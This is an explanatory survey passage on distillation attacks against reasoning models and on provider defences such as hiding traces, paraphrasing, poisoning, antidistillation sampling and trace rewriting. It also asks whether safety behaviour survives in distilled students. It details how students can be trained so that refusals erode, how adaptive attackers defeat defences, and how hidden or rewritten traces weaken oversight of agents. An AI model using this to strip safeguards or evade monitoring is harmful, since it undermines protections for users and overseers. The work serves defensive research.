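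Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning by itself can extend a model's reasoning beyond the limits of its base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) argues that it can if the trainer chooses and orders problems according to what the model can already solve, and cites other work in which longer training had a similar effect. If this is right, an attacker could develop the same abilities in a student without a teacher's answers, though having them would save time and computation.

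Reinforcement learning after distillation rewards correct answers whether or not the teacher would have given them, so the student can become more accurate while its behaviour moves further from the teacher's.

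## What is lost when the provider hides or alters the answers

A provider can limit what an attacker records by withholding the teacher's reasoning trace or by altering the released text so that a student learns less from it. Google's Gemini models used to show users their traces but quickly stopped, probably because Google feared distillation, according to Interconnects. Some prominent early research on reasoning had built on those traces, so hiding them also hurt honest users.

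### What disappears with the trace

In answering the earlier prompt "What is 17 × 24?", the teacher might work out that 17 × 25 is 425, subtract 17, and write 418 by mistake. It might then check by another route, get 340 + 68 = 408, and correct its answer. A summary of this might read "multiplied 17 by 25 and subtracted 17". A student can learn the method from that summary, but not how to check its work or what to do when two results disagree. Li and colleagues' students learned mostly this structure of checking and correcting from maths traces, so a summary tends to omit what is most useful for training.

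Hiding the trace also makes training text more expensive, because customers pay for the reasoning tokens whether or not they see them (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). If the teacher writes 15,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and then 1,000 tokens of summary and answer, the attacker pays for 16,000 tokens but can train on only 1,000, so each usable token costs 16 times as much as it would with the trace visible.

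The attacker can still aim at the right target, though. Write $z$ for the trace. The teacher first draws $z$ and then draws an answer $y$ that depends on it, so the answers a customer sees follow the distribution

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Hiding $z$ does not change the left-hand side, and every recorded answer is still a draw from it. In principle, a student could match everything customers see without seeing a trace.

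The student's probability of giving $y$ is a similar sum over all the reasoning it might write, and nobody can compute that sum. Ordinary cross-entropy training on questions and answers instead raises $q_\theta(y \mid x, \varnothing)$, the probability that the student gives the answer with no reasoning. For "408", this means learning to do the multiplication within the fixed amount of computation a transformer performs before each token. That may be feasible for a two-digit multiplication, but it is probably hopeless for a competition problem that took the teacher 15,000 tokens.

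### Answers without their working

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) measured the effect of giving a student only the results. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, answered 3,000 maths problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests. Jiang applied nine defences separately to the stored answers and trained a Qwen2.5-7B student on each version, plus one on the unaltered answers. Because all the students' data came from the same answers, any large difference between the students should be due to the defence.

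One defence removed the working from answers, leaving only the final result of a maths problem, or a program's code without its explanatory comments. The student's score on MATH-500 fell from 67.8% to 31.4%, which Jiang says is substantially worse than the base model did before any training. On a test of 164 programming problems, the score rose from 91.5% to 93.9%, a difference of four problems.

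Jiang suggests that a student can still learn from code after this treatment because code already contains its own reasoning. A program that sorts a list includes every step of the sorting, so a student that imitates the program also imitates the method. That is plausible, but the base model was already capable, and a student that solves more than 90% of the problems leaves little room for a defence to show any effect. We can't tell from this result whether a student could learn difficult programming, such as finding a fault in a large unfamiliar codebase, from finished code alone.

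Two differences limit how far the maths result applies to commercial services. The teacher ran with its long reasoning mode switched off, so there was no hidden trace. Jiang also removed the worked solution that a customer would normally read in the answer, which is more than a provider removes by hiding a trace.

The other problem is that the teacher's own accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 78.4% to 12.6% when Jiang tested the answers as customers would receive them, with the working removed. Jiang describes this defence as editing answers that the teacher has already finished, so removing the working should leave the final results unchanged. The 66-point drop suggests that the editing also lost or garbled many results, or that the scoring program failed to find them. If the results were missing, the student trained on many broken maths answers, and the fall to 31.4% overstates the harm done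 by missing reasoning alone.

I expect a cleaner experiment would find an effect in the same direction, because training on results alone rewards a student for skipping the steps it needs.

### Exact traces against summaries

Providers of reasoning models usually return a summary of the trace, so the most important comparison for them is between summaries and exact traces. OpenAI made this comparison in November 2026 and published the results in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. It trained students on coding and defensive security work, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with a small amount of reinforcement learning. O'Shei reports that students given exact traces outperformed those given high-level summaries.

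The reinforcement learning made this a more demanding test than fine-tuning alone, because it gave the students trained on summaries a chance to catch up. They did not catch up, at least with light training. A determined attacker would train for longer, which might narrow the gap.

OpenAI also has an interest in the result, because it helps justify hiding something that customers pay for. Exact traces may not be better for every student. In the experiments by Li, Yue and colleagues, Qwen students with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short solutions than from long traces. For a student that small, a good summary might be no worse than the trace, but a summary written for customers may not work as well as a short solution written in full.

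### Learning from what the teacher does

Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, left the traces out altogether when they trained students to work as agents.

An agent's visible record reveals much more about its hidden reasoning than a maths answer does. When the teacher fixes a bug, the record shows each action that its reasoning led it to take, whereas the maths answer "408" shows only the final result. The provider can't hide these actions, because the customer is paying for them.

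The researchers trained students on the teacher's actions and left the space for reasoning empty. To preserve each student's ability to reason, a second term in the loss used KL divergence to keep it close to its initial model on text it had generated. For the test, the researchers switched reasoning back on. The students reasoned in their own style but acted more like the teacher, which the researchers call cross-format transfer. In the notation above, training raised $q_\theta(y \mid x, \varnothing)$, and the improvement carried over to $q_\theta(y \mid x, z)$, where $z$ is the student's own reasoning.

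This may be why their students improved while Jiang's got worse at maths. Nothing in Jiang's training preserved the student's habit of working step by step, and training on results alone could overwrite it. But the tasks were so different that this is only a guess.

The researchers also tried adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning to the actions. The scores below are success rates on AppWorld, a test in which an agent completes everyday tasks in simulated apps:

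| Student | Teacher | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Actions | 7% | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.6-27B | Actions | 12% | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Actions and summaries | 7% | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.6 Luna | Visible outputs and the provider's summaries | 7% | 48% |

With the same teacher, summaries raised the small student's score from 18% to 35%, well above that of a student eight times its size trained only on the actions. Summaries help an attacker a lot, even if exact traces help more.

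The last row is closest to a real distillation attack, because GPT-5.6 Luna is a closed model whose traces outsiders don't see. Its student scored 13 points higher than the one trained on Qwen's actions and summaries, but both the teacher and the summaries changed, so the gain could come from either. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software, the same method raised the 4-billion-parameter student's score from 3% to 28%.

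These numbers are consistent with OpenAI's. Kopiczko and colleagues measured how far a student rose above its starting point, whereas OpenAI measured how far students with summaries fell short of students with traces. A student can gain 25 points from visible outputs and summaries and still lack whatever the traces would have added. If the provider hides the traces, an attacker can still make a copy, but it will be worse than one made from the same number of answers with traces. How much worse is hard to say in general, and probably depends on how much of the teacher's skill shows in its actions.

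For contract law, this suggests that hiding the trace protects bare answers better than explained ones. If the teacher's visible answer to the bakery question states the rule, applies it to the facts and mentions the exception, the student already has most of the reasoning, whereas an answer of just "usually yes" gives the student almost none.

### Keeping the hidden traces hidden

A provider that withholds its model's reasoning traces also has to stop people from obtaining them by other means. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that one of the three Chinese laboratories it accused of distillation attacks had tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces.

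Anthropic and OpenAI have both since published figures for how much their defences have improved. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99% less data, on early evidence. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives an equivalent range, reporting that the number of reasoning tokens extracted was "10 to 100 times lower". OpenAI's own trial attacks extracted protected reasoning 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), describes both numbers as averages over internal tests.

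Anthropic estimates what real distillers obtained, but it can count only the harvesting it recognises. If some distillers moved to a route it doesn't watch, its figures would show a reduction that hadn't happened. OpenAI knows exactly how many of its trial attacks succeeded, but the trials cover only the kinds of attack its staff thought of, and a real attacker will look for others.

Anthropic's range is also wide, since a 90% reduction leaves ten times as much as a 99% reduction. A campaign that used to collect 10 million answers with their reasoning (an invented number) would now collect between 100,000 and 1 million. Yan and colleagues used only 448,000 answers for their student, and 50,000 were enough for good results in competition maths. A 90% reduction could therefore still leave enough for a narrow domain, while a 99% reduction would hurt anyone trying to copy a broad range of skills.

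Apart from distillers, the people who lose most from hidden reasoning are probably those who run agents with little supervision. O'Shei argues that they need the trace to see when an agent has stopped following orders, ideally before it does something destructive. When users see less of the reasoning, an agent that has gone wrong can run for longer before anyone notices. O'Shei accepts that traces aren't always reliable. A summary also gives some warning, but it can leave out the unusual step that should have worried the user.

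### Paraphrases, planted errors and shorter answers

A provider can also change the text instead of hiding it. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". That is hard because customers and distillers receive the same text.

Jiang tested several simple changes. In the paraphrasing defence, a second model rewrote each answer, with instructions that ranged from staying close to the original to restructuring it freely. In the poisoning defence, the teacher replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of its answers with plausible wrong ones. A third defence cut answers off after 512 or 1,024 tokens. The last column shows what the same defence did to the answers that customers receive (calculated from the proportional losses that Jiang reports):

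| Defence | Student, maths | Student, programming | Student, conversation (out of 10) | Teacher, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | about 78% |
| Free paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | about 72% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | about 75% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | about 60% |
| Cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | about 68% |
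| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

Paraphrasing the answers did little to prevent copying. The student trained on the freest paraphrases scored higher in maths than the one trained on the original answers, and a medium setting gave the lowest score of the three, 63.4%. With 500 questions, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 2 points, so these differences don't show any effect. The paraphrasing model also broke some of the teacher's programs, which left customers with more faulty code. The share of programs that passed their tests fell from 98.8% to between 87% and 90%.

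Jiang's paraphraser was another copy of the model that the student started from. It may have put the teacher's answers into wording that the student found easy to learn, and a paraphraser whose style was less like the student's might hurt the training more. The tests measured the student's accuracy but not how closely it imitated the teacher, and a student trained on paraphrases should sound less like the teacher.

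Replacing correct answers with wrong ones harms customers far more than it harms the attacker. With 30% of answers replaced, the teacher's maths score fell by about 18 points and the student's by 1.2. This fits the earlier finding that a capable teacher's wrong solutions teach a student nearly as much as its right ones. The student's conversation score fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, but at 30% it had lost only 0.57 points out of 10. An attacker who can check answers would throw the wrong ones away, whereas a customer who asks about a deadline in a contract may have no way to tell that the answer is wrong.

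In 26 of the 27 combinations of defence and test, the student kept at least 93% of the score it had without the defence. The exception was maths with the working removed. Averaged over the three tests, removing the working lowered the student's scores by 19%, but it lowered the teacher's by 31%.

### Choosing words that teach badly

Unlike Jiang's defences, antidistillation sampling (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) takes account of how a student learns. It changes the teacher's choice of each token so that the text still reads like something the teacher would plausibly write, but training on it makes a student worse.

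The provider doesn't know which student the attacker will train, so it uses a stand-in, the proxy, with weights $\theta_P$. Let $\ell(\theta_P)$ be the proxy's loss on a set of good reasoning traces, where a higher loss means worse reasoning. For each token $k$ that the teacher might write next, the provider wants to know how much one step of training on $k$ would raise that loss:

$$\Delta(k) = \ell\big(\theta_P + \eta\, \nabla \log q_{\theta_P}(k)\big) - \ell(\theta_P)$$

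Here $q_{\theta_P}(k)$ is the proxy's probability for the token, given the text so far, and $\eta$ is the size of the training step. The teacher then draws its next token from an adjusted distribution,

$$\tilde p(k) \propto p(k)^{1/\tau}\, e^{\lambda \Delta(k)}$$

where $\tau$ is the usual temperature. The provider sets $\lambda$, which controls how much quality it will give up to harm a student. At $\lambda = 0$, the teacher writes as it normally would.

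Calculating $\Delta$ directly would be absurdly slow. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would take 100,000 training steps, each followed by a full test of the proxy, to choose a single word. But for small steps, $\Delta(k)$ is proportional to the inner product of two gradients, $\nabla \ell(\theta_P)$ and $\nabla \log q_{\theta_P}(k)$, and the first of these is the same for every token. The provider can compute it once, call it $g$, and use the approximation

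$$\hat\Delta(k) = \frac{\log q_{\theta_P + \epsilon g}(k) - \log q_{\theta_P - \epsilon g}(k)}{2\epsilon}$$

with a small number $\epsilon$. The formula compares two copies of the proxy. Moving the weights along $g$ makes one copy slightly worse at reasoning, and moving them the other way makes the other slightly better. A token gets a high score if the worse copy finds it more likely than the better copy does. The provider prepares both copies in advance and runs each of them once for every token the teacher writes.

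Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their scores $\hat\Delta$ are −0.5, 1 and 0 (invented numbers, at a temperature of 1):

| Setting | Token A | Token B | Token C | KL divergence from the teacher's normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$ | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.22 |

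Token B is poor training data for the proxy, so the teacher writes it more often. A token that the teacher would almost never write stays rare at these settings, which keeps the text sensible. For example, multiplying a one-in-a-million chance by $e$ still leaves it below three in a million.

The last column also gives the smallest divergence the attacker can expect, because even a student that learned perfectly from the altered text would match $\tilde p$, not $p$. The attacker might not notice. In the experiments, the student's loss on its training text fell as usual, while its loss on a separate set of traces rose. If the attacker held back some of the recorded answers for testing, those would be altered too, so the attacker would see nothing wrong until they tested the student on an independent benchmark.

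In the main experiments, the teacher was DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. The proxy was a Qwen model, so the provider had guessed the student's model family wrong, as would often happen in practice. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the teacher scored 72% and a student trained on its normal traces reached up to 52%. At a setting that lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 4%, the student's accuracy fell to as little as 40%. Raising the teacher's temperature until its accuracy fell by the same amount left the student at about 52%, so the teacher's lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the student's drop. In another comparison, the teacher's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, while the student's fell from 65% to 56%.

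This is a much better trade-off than any Jiang found, but it doesn't hold when the provider wants to stop distillation altogether. Savani and colleagues had to let the teacher's accuracy fall to about 70% on one benchmark to make students do worse than before training, and few customers would accept that. The sampling also roughly doubled the computation per token, because the proxy was about half the teacher's size and ran twice. A smaller proxy would need less computation, though it might predict the effect on the student less accurately.

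The traces in these experiments were at most 2,048 tokens long, far shorter than those of current reasoning models. The students also weren't trained further with reinforcement learning, which Javaheri and colleagues argue can easily break such defences.

### Rewriting the trace afterwards

The provider could also let the teacher reason normally, then rewrite the trace before anyone sees it. This avoids one weakness of antidistillation sampling, in which the teacher continues from text that includes the altered tokens, so they can cause the teacher itself to make errors.

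In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), Ma, Yeoh and colleagues tried to rewrite traces so that they would be less useful for training, both by instructing a language model to do the rewriting and by using gradient-based methods. According to a summary of the paper, the answers stayed correct, and the simpler approach, giving instructions, strongly reduced what students learned while improving the teacher's own performance.

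That seems to conflict with Jiang's proposal that any change which keeps an answer correct and preserves its meaning will also preserve what a student can learn from it. Jiang stressed that this was an observation from one pair of models, not a proof, and trace rewriting may be a counterexample. Or the rewriting may keep the gist of the trace but lose some of its content. Li and colleagues showed that students perform much worse when steps are missing or out of order, but a reader who wants only the answer might not notice that a few steps were gone. In that case, the rewritten trace would be closer to a summary than to a paraphrase, and both results could be right.

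Rewriting can also add a watermark, a pattern in the text that a student picks up during training and that the teacher's owner can later test for. The watermark doesn't make the copy worse, but it could help prove where the copy came from. According to the paper's summary, detection was reliable, with no false alarms.

Even if rewriting a reasoning trace doesn't reduce accuracy, it gives customers a less honest record. Someone who reads the trace to find out why an agent deleted a file would see text that another model had deliberately changed. An openly labelled summary might be better than rewritten text that looks like the original reasoning.

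### When the student picks its examples

Most of these tests assume a passive student, which trains on every recorded answer and gives them all equal weight. *The Distillation Game* (2026) treats the problem as a contest between a teacher, which has to remain useful to its customers, and a student that adapts to the defence. The student adapts by deciding which of the released examples to emphasise. In the notation of step three, it minimises

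$$-\sum_i w_i \log q_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

with larger weights $w_i$ on the examples that seem to help and smaller ones on those that don't. A passive student sets every $w_i$ to 1.

On the maths problem sets GSM8K and MATH, defences that looked strong against passive students leaked substantially more to adaptive ones. This may be because a defence doesn't spoil every answer equally. The provider can't change the teacher's text too much without annoying customers, so some answers probably come through almost untouched, and the student can rely on those.

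Reweighting is a modest ability that any real distiller already has. The researchers left out richer forms of adaptation, such as rewriting the answers before training on them, so even their measurement may underestimate the leak. Jiang makes a similar point about *DistillGuard*, where the attacker sent each prompt once and trained on whatever came back. Such a test can rule out a defence, because a cleverer attacker would also defeat it, but passing is only weak evidence that the defence works.

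The attacker needs a way to judge which examples help. This judgment is harder in contract law than in mathematics, so altering the answers might be a better defense there, but nobody seems to have tested this.

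## Whether safety behaviour and other traits are copied

Suppose a customer asks the finished contract-law assistant how to forge a landlord's signature. The teacher would refuse, but the student might answer because the attacker never asked the teacher a question like that.

The training loss covers only the prompts the attacker sends. If those are all ordinary questions, the student can match the teacher closely on them and still answer dangerous ones differently. Its answers to dangerous questions depend on the base model's safety training and on side effects of the new training.

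Those side effects probably make the student more likely to answer. A refusal often opens with words such as "I can't", so the first token of a reply largely determines whether the student helps. Training on each helpful answer lowers the probability of "I can't" at that position. The records contain only harmless questions, but the student uses the same weights for dangerous ones, so it can become less likely to refuse those too. An attacker who filters out refusals removes the few examples that would make refusing more likely.

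### The medical-model experiment

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, tried this with a medical model. They took 48,000 prompts from four public sets of medical questions and sent them to Meditron-7B, always recording its most likely answer. From the results they picked 25,000 pairs at random and trained LLaMA-3 8B on them for three passes, using rank-8 LoRA adapters. Training took 16 hours on one GPU, and they put the cost at about $12. (The teacher processed 27.8 million tokens, which could cost up to about $1,100 at Claude Fable 5.2's output price.)

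They then gave three models 50 handwritten prompts about medical misuse, in ten categories, and had a safety classifier judge the answers:

| Model | Answered instead of refusing | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B, the teacher | 14% | 66% |
| LLaMA-3 8B, untouched | 78% | 46% |
| LLaMA-3 8B, the student | 94% | 86% |

In Jahan and Sun's study, the student gave more unsafe answers than either its teacher or the model it started from, although its training data came from harmless medical questions. They conclude that distillation transfers medical skill but not safety.

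The test used only 50 prompts, but the difference between student and teacher is unlikely to be luck. The student gave 43 unsafe answers and the teacher gave 33, and their safety verdicts differed on 10 prompts. The student must therefore have been unsafe on every prompt where the teacher was, plus 10 more. If the two were equally safe, all 10 differences would go the same way in only about one in 500 such tests. The gap was similar on 5,000 machine-written prompts, where 65% of the student's answers were unsafe, compared with 49% of the teacher's and 48% of the untouched model's.

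It's harder to say what the student failed to copy. The teacher was unsafe on 66% of the handwritten prompts, compared with 46% for the untouched LLaMA. A perfect copy of the teacher would therefore have risen by 20 points, so half of the student's 40-point rise isn't evidence of a failure to copy. The teacher's two scores are also hard to reconcile. If it refused 86% of the prompts and was unsafe on 66%, at least 52% of its responses were counted as both refusals and unsafe answers. Some may have opened with a warning and then helped, but the classifier could also have misjudged them.

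The evidence that medical skill transferred is also weak, because it consists only of text similarity scores. On BERTScore, which compares two texts by meaning, training lowered the student's similarity to the teacher from 0.50 for the untouched LLaMA to 0.42. On a second measure, similarity rose slightly, from 0.32 to 0.35. The paper's discussion section gives higher figures for similarity to the teacher, but those above come from its results table, which lists both the student and its base model.

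The student was also slightly larger than its teacher. In an attack on a commercial service, the teacher is typically much larger than the student and would probably refuse far more reliably, so there would be more safety behaviour that the student could fail to copy.

The most important gap is that Jahan and Sun didn't train a control, such as a second LLaMA trained on the same questions with the datasets' own reference answers. Without one, we can't tell whether learning from Meditron made the student less safe or whether any fine-tuning on medical questions would have. Their smaller runs provide some support for the second explanation, since a student trained on only 1,000 pairs was already unsafe on 68% of the prompts, compared with 46% before training.

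### Harmless fine-tuning also weakens refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning on ordinary, commonly used datasets weakens a model's safety training even when nobody intends it, though less than fine-tuning on malicious data does.

Models can lose their safety behaviour quickly. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on models that almost never complied with harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, compliance rose to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

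But whether fine-tuning weakens refusals depends on the kind of data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 1,600 general instructions and answers raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%, depending on the dataset and the random seed. Training it on maths problems or on MedQA, one of the medical sets that Jahan and Sun used, left compliance below 2%. MedQA didn't substantially weaken refusals in any of the other models either.

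Medical questions themselves therefore probably did not make Jahan and Sun's student unsafe. Their student trained for roughly 4,700 updates, compared with 200, and learned from another model's answers. Their base model also answered 78% of the misuse prompts before training, so it had few refusals to lose. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

A more direct comparison comes from Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They trained three small chat models on about 15,000 harmless instructions, once with the dataset's own answers alone and once with a larger teacher's probabilities as well. The scores are the rates at which the models complied with harmful requests on two tests:

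| Student | Test | Before training | Fine-tuning alone | With distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

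In four of the six rows, distillation and plain fine-tuning end up within about two points of each other. In the other two, both on HarmBench, distillation does clearly more harm. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from training on harmless answers, whoever wrote them, although a teacher can add to it, at least when the student sees the teacher's probabilities.

The format of the training text also mattered. When Budathoki and colleagues trained the Gemma student without the markers that separate the user's message from the reply, but tested it with them, its compliance on SORRY-Bench rose to only 19.2%, compared with 51.4% when the training text included the markers. An attacker who wants a chat assistant will normally include them, which does more damage to the student's safety behaviour.

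### The student still recognises a harmful request

A model that stops refusing harmful requests may no longer distinguish them from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but answer anyway. Cao and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell these cases apart. They fitted the probes to each original model and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

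The probes distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly at the last token of the request in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. But in models that had become more compliant, the separation between the two kinds of request, measured just before the reply begins, had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size. The models could still detect harm, but the connection between detecting it and refusing had weakened.

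Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They halved a fine-tuned model's compliance, without changing its weights, by making it start its reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase. A few safety examples also restored refusals. If an attacker's student works in the same way, its missing refusals should be easy to restore.

### Traits in sequences of numbers

A student can also pick up traits that nobody asked about. Cloud and colleagues discovered the most surprising case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

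1. An instruction tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random three-digit numbers, and a program discards any reply that contains anything else.
3. A student trains on the numbers, without seeing the instruction.
4. Asked for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" much more often than before.

In the original experiments, this worked when the teacher and the student started from the same model. According to Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation relies on that shared starting point. In outline, let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the shared base model and $\theta_0 + \delta$ the teacher's weights, with $\delta$ a small change that produces the trait. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about $J\delta$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs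 with respect to the weights. One gradient step on half the squared difference moves the student by $\Delta\theta = \eta J^\top J \delta$, and therefore

$$\delta \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step never points away from the teacher's change, even if the input is a list of numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the guarantee no longer holds. (An instruction doesn't change the teacher's weights, so for the cat example the argument works only if the instruction acts like such a change.)

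Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found evidence that the instruction giving the teacher a trait shifts its internal activations in one main direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Different models represent concepts differently, which would explain why traits rarely pass from one model to another in this way. When Blank and colleagues shifted the activations of the open model OLMo in its own direction for a trait, OLMo became worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same trait.

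Tang and colleagues have since shown that a shared base model isn't strictly necessary. They trained very small models on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
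| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models does occur, but it is usually tiny. It was more reliable when students learned from the teacher's probabilities, with a preference transferring in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is easier to explain, because the probabilities include those for animal names. When Tang and colleagues removed the names from the loss, transfer fell sharply.

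The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues raised one Qwen student's rate of answering "wolf" from 8.9% to 50.4%, but only when the test used the same system instruction as the training. With no instruction, the rate was 12.9%. The transfer also depended on the rank of the LoRA adapter and disappeared under full fine-tuning, although Tang and colleagues found transfer with full fine-tuning in a 160-million-parameter model.

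A teacher can also pass on its safety behaviour to a student that shares its base model. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, trained students on answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts. The answers came from teachers with the same starting weights as the students. When the teachers' safety was intact, the students complied with 2% (Llama) and 6% (Qwen) of harmful requests, about as few as their teachers. The researchers then suppressed the teachers' tendency to refuse, which raised the teachers' compliance to 97% (Llama) and 92% (Qwen). New students trained on these teachers' answers to the harmless prompts complied with 33% (Llama) and 60% (Qwen) of harmful requests.

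The students of intact teachers show that distillation on harmless data doesn't always weaken refusals. Presumably, when teacher and student are nearly identical, the teacher's answers are so close to what the student would have written that training changes little. An attacker copying a closed commercial model rarely has a nearly identical model to start from.

### Dispositions in ordinary answers

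*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) used a method much closer to a distillation attack than training on number sequences. The researchers made one version of Qwen3-32B more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and another less willing. Both versions and the unaltered model answered the same science and technology questions. The researchers kept only the correct answers, which contained no harmful requests or refusals, and used them to train students built on other base models.

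They tested the students on scenarios in which an agent has to choose between its objective and avoiding a risk to people. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each student avoided the harm:

| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Unaltered teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

Every student learned from correct answers to the same questions, yet the teacher's disposition made a difference of more than 20 points. The teachers had no such consistent effect on whether students refused harmful requests. A student can evidently copy how its teacher weighs harm without copying its refusals, so "safety" isn't a single trait that transfers as a whole. The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and the Granite student showed little of it with those teachers.

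The two altered teachers would have chosen different words at only about 2% of positions, often ordinary words such as "how". Leaving those positions out of the loss cut the gap between students by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen. Having another model paraphrase the answers changed the size of the gap but didn't remove it. A student may therefore still pick up some of the teacher's dispositions even if the attacker rewrites the teacher's answers before training.

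Other studies found less transfer. In *DART* (2026), a student learned its teacher's reasoning about when people's differences justify treating them differently, but not the unstated limits that kept the teacher's answers safe. Tang and Yen had deliberately made their teachers differ from each other, and a commercial model's ordinary caution may be harder for a student to learn than those differences.

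### Turns of phrase and borrowed names

A teacher's phrasing is among the easiest traits to copy, as the 2023 models trained on ChatGPT's answers showed. Self-descriptions appear less often in the data, since a model mostly gives its name or its maker's name when someone asks. If the dataset includes such answers, training with cross-entropy teaches the student to give the teacher's name as its own. An attacker can remove names with a simple find-and-replace, but recurring sentence patterns are harder to remove because they have no keyword to search for.

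The name a model gives for itself is weak evidence of whether it was trained through a distillation attack. A model that uses another model's name has probably trained on that model's text, but the text could have come from conversations that people posted online. A developer who did carry out an attack may have made sure that the student gives its own name.

### Do distilled models lack safeguards?

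In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that American companies build into their own models. The Frontier Model Forum mostly said that safeguards may be lost, but when discussing coding it stated more firmly that distilled models learn little, if any, of their source's safety training. Neither organisation supported its claim with safety tests of a released model.

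Such a test would be hard to interpret because a developer normally does its own safety training after distillation, and both stages affect the released model's refusal rate. A high rate may come from the developer's training rather than the teacher, while a low rate may mean only that the developer chose not to train for refusals or that the base model never refused much. Testers would need the base model and a version saved straight after distillation to separate these causes, which outsiders rarely have.

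In laboratory studies, training on harmless answers doesn't reliably copy a teacher's refusals, and it often weakens the refusals the student's base model already had. However, Tang and Yen's results suggest that a student of a cautious teacher might inherit some of its caution. Some safeguards, such as separate filters and account monitoring, can't transfer because they are part of the teacher's service, not its weights.

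A developer can still add its own safeguards. Tang and Yen trained their students further with direct preference optimisation, using general safety data. For the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher, this reduced compliance on HarmBench from 20.5% to 4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on knowledge questions. However, supervised fine-tuning on prompts from the same safety dataset raised compliance to about 60%.

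A developer that tests only for refusals can also miss a difference that remains after refusals are restored. After preference training, the same student avoided harm in 39% of the agent scenarios, compared with 52% for the student of the unaltered teacher.

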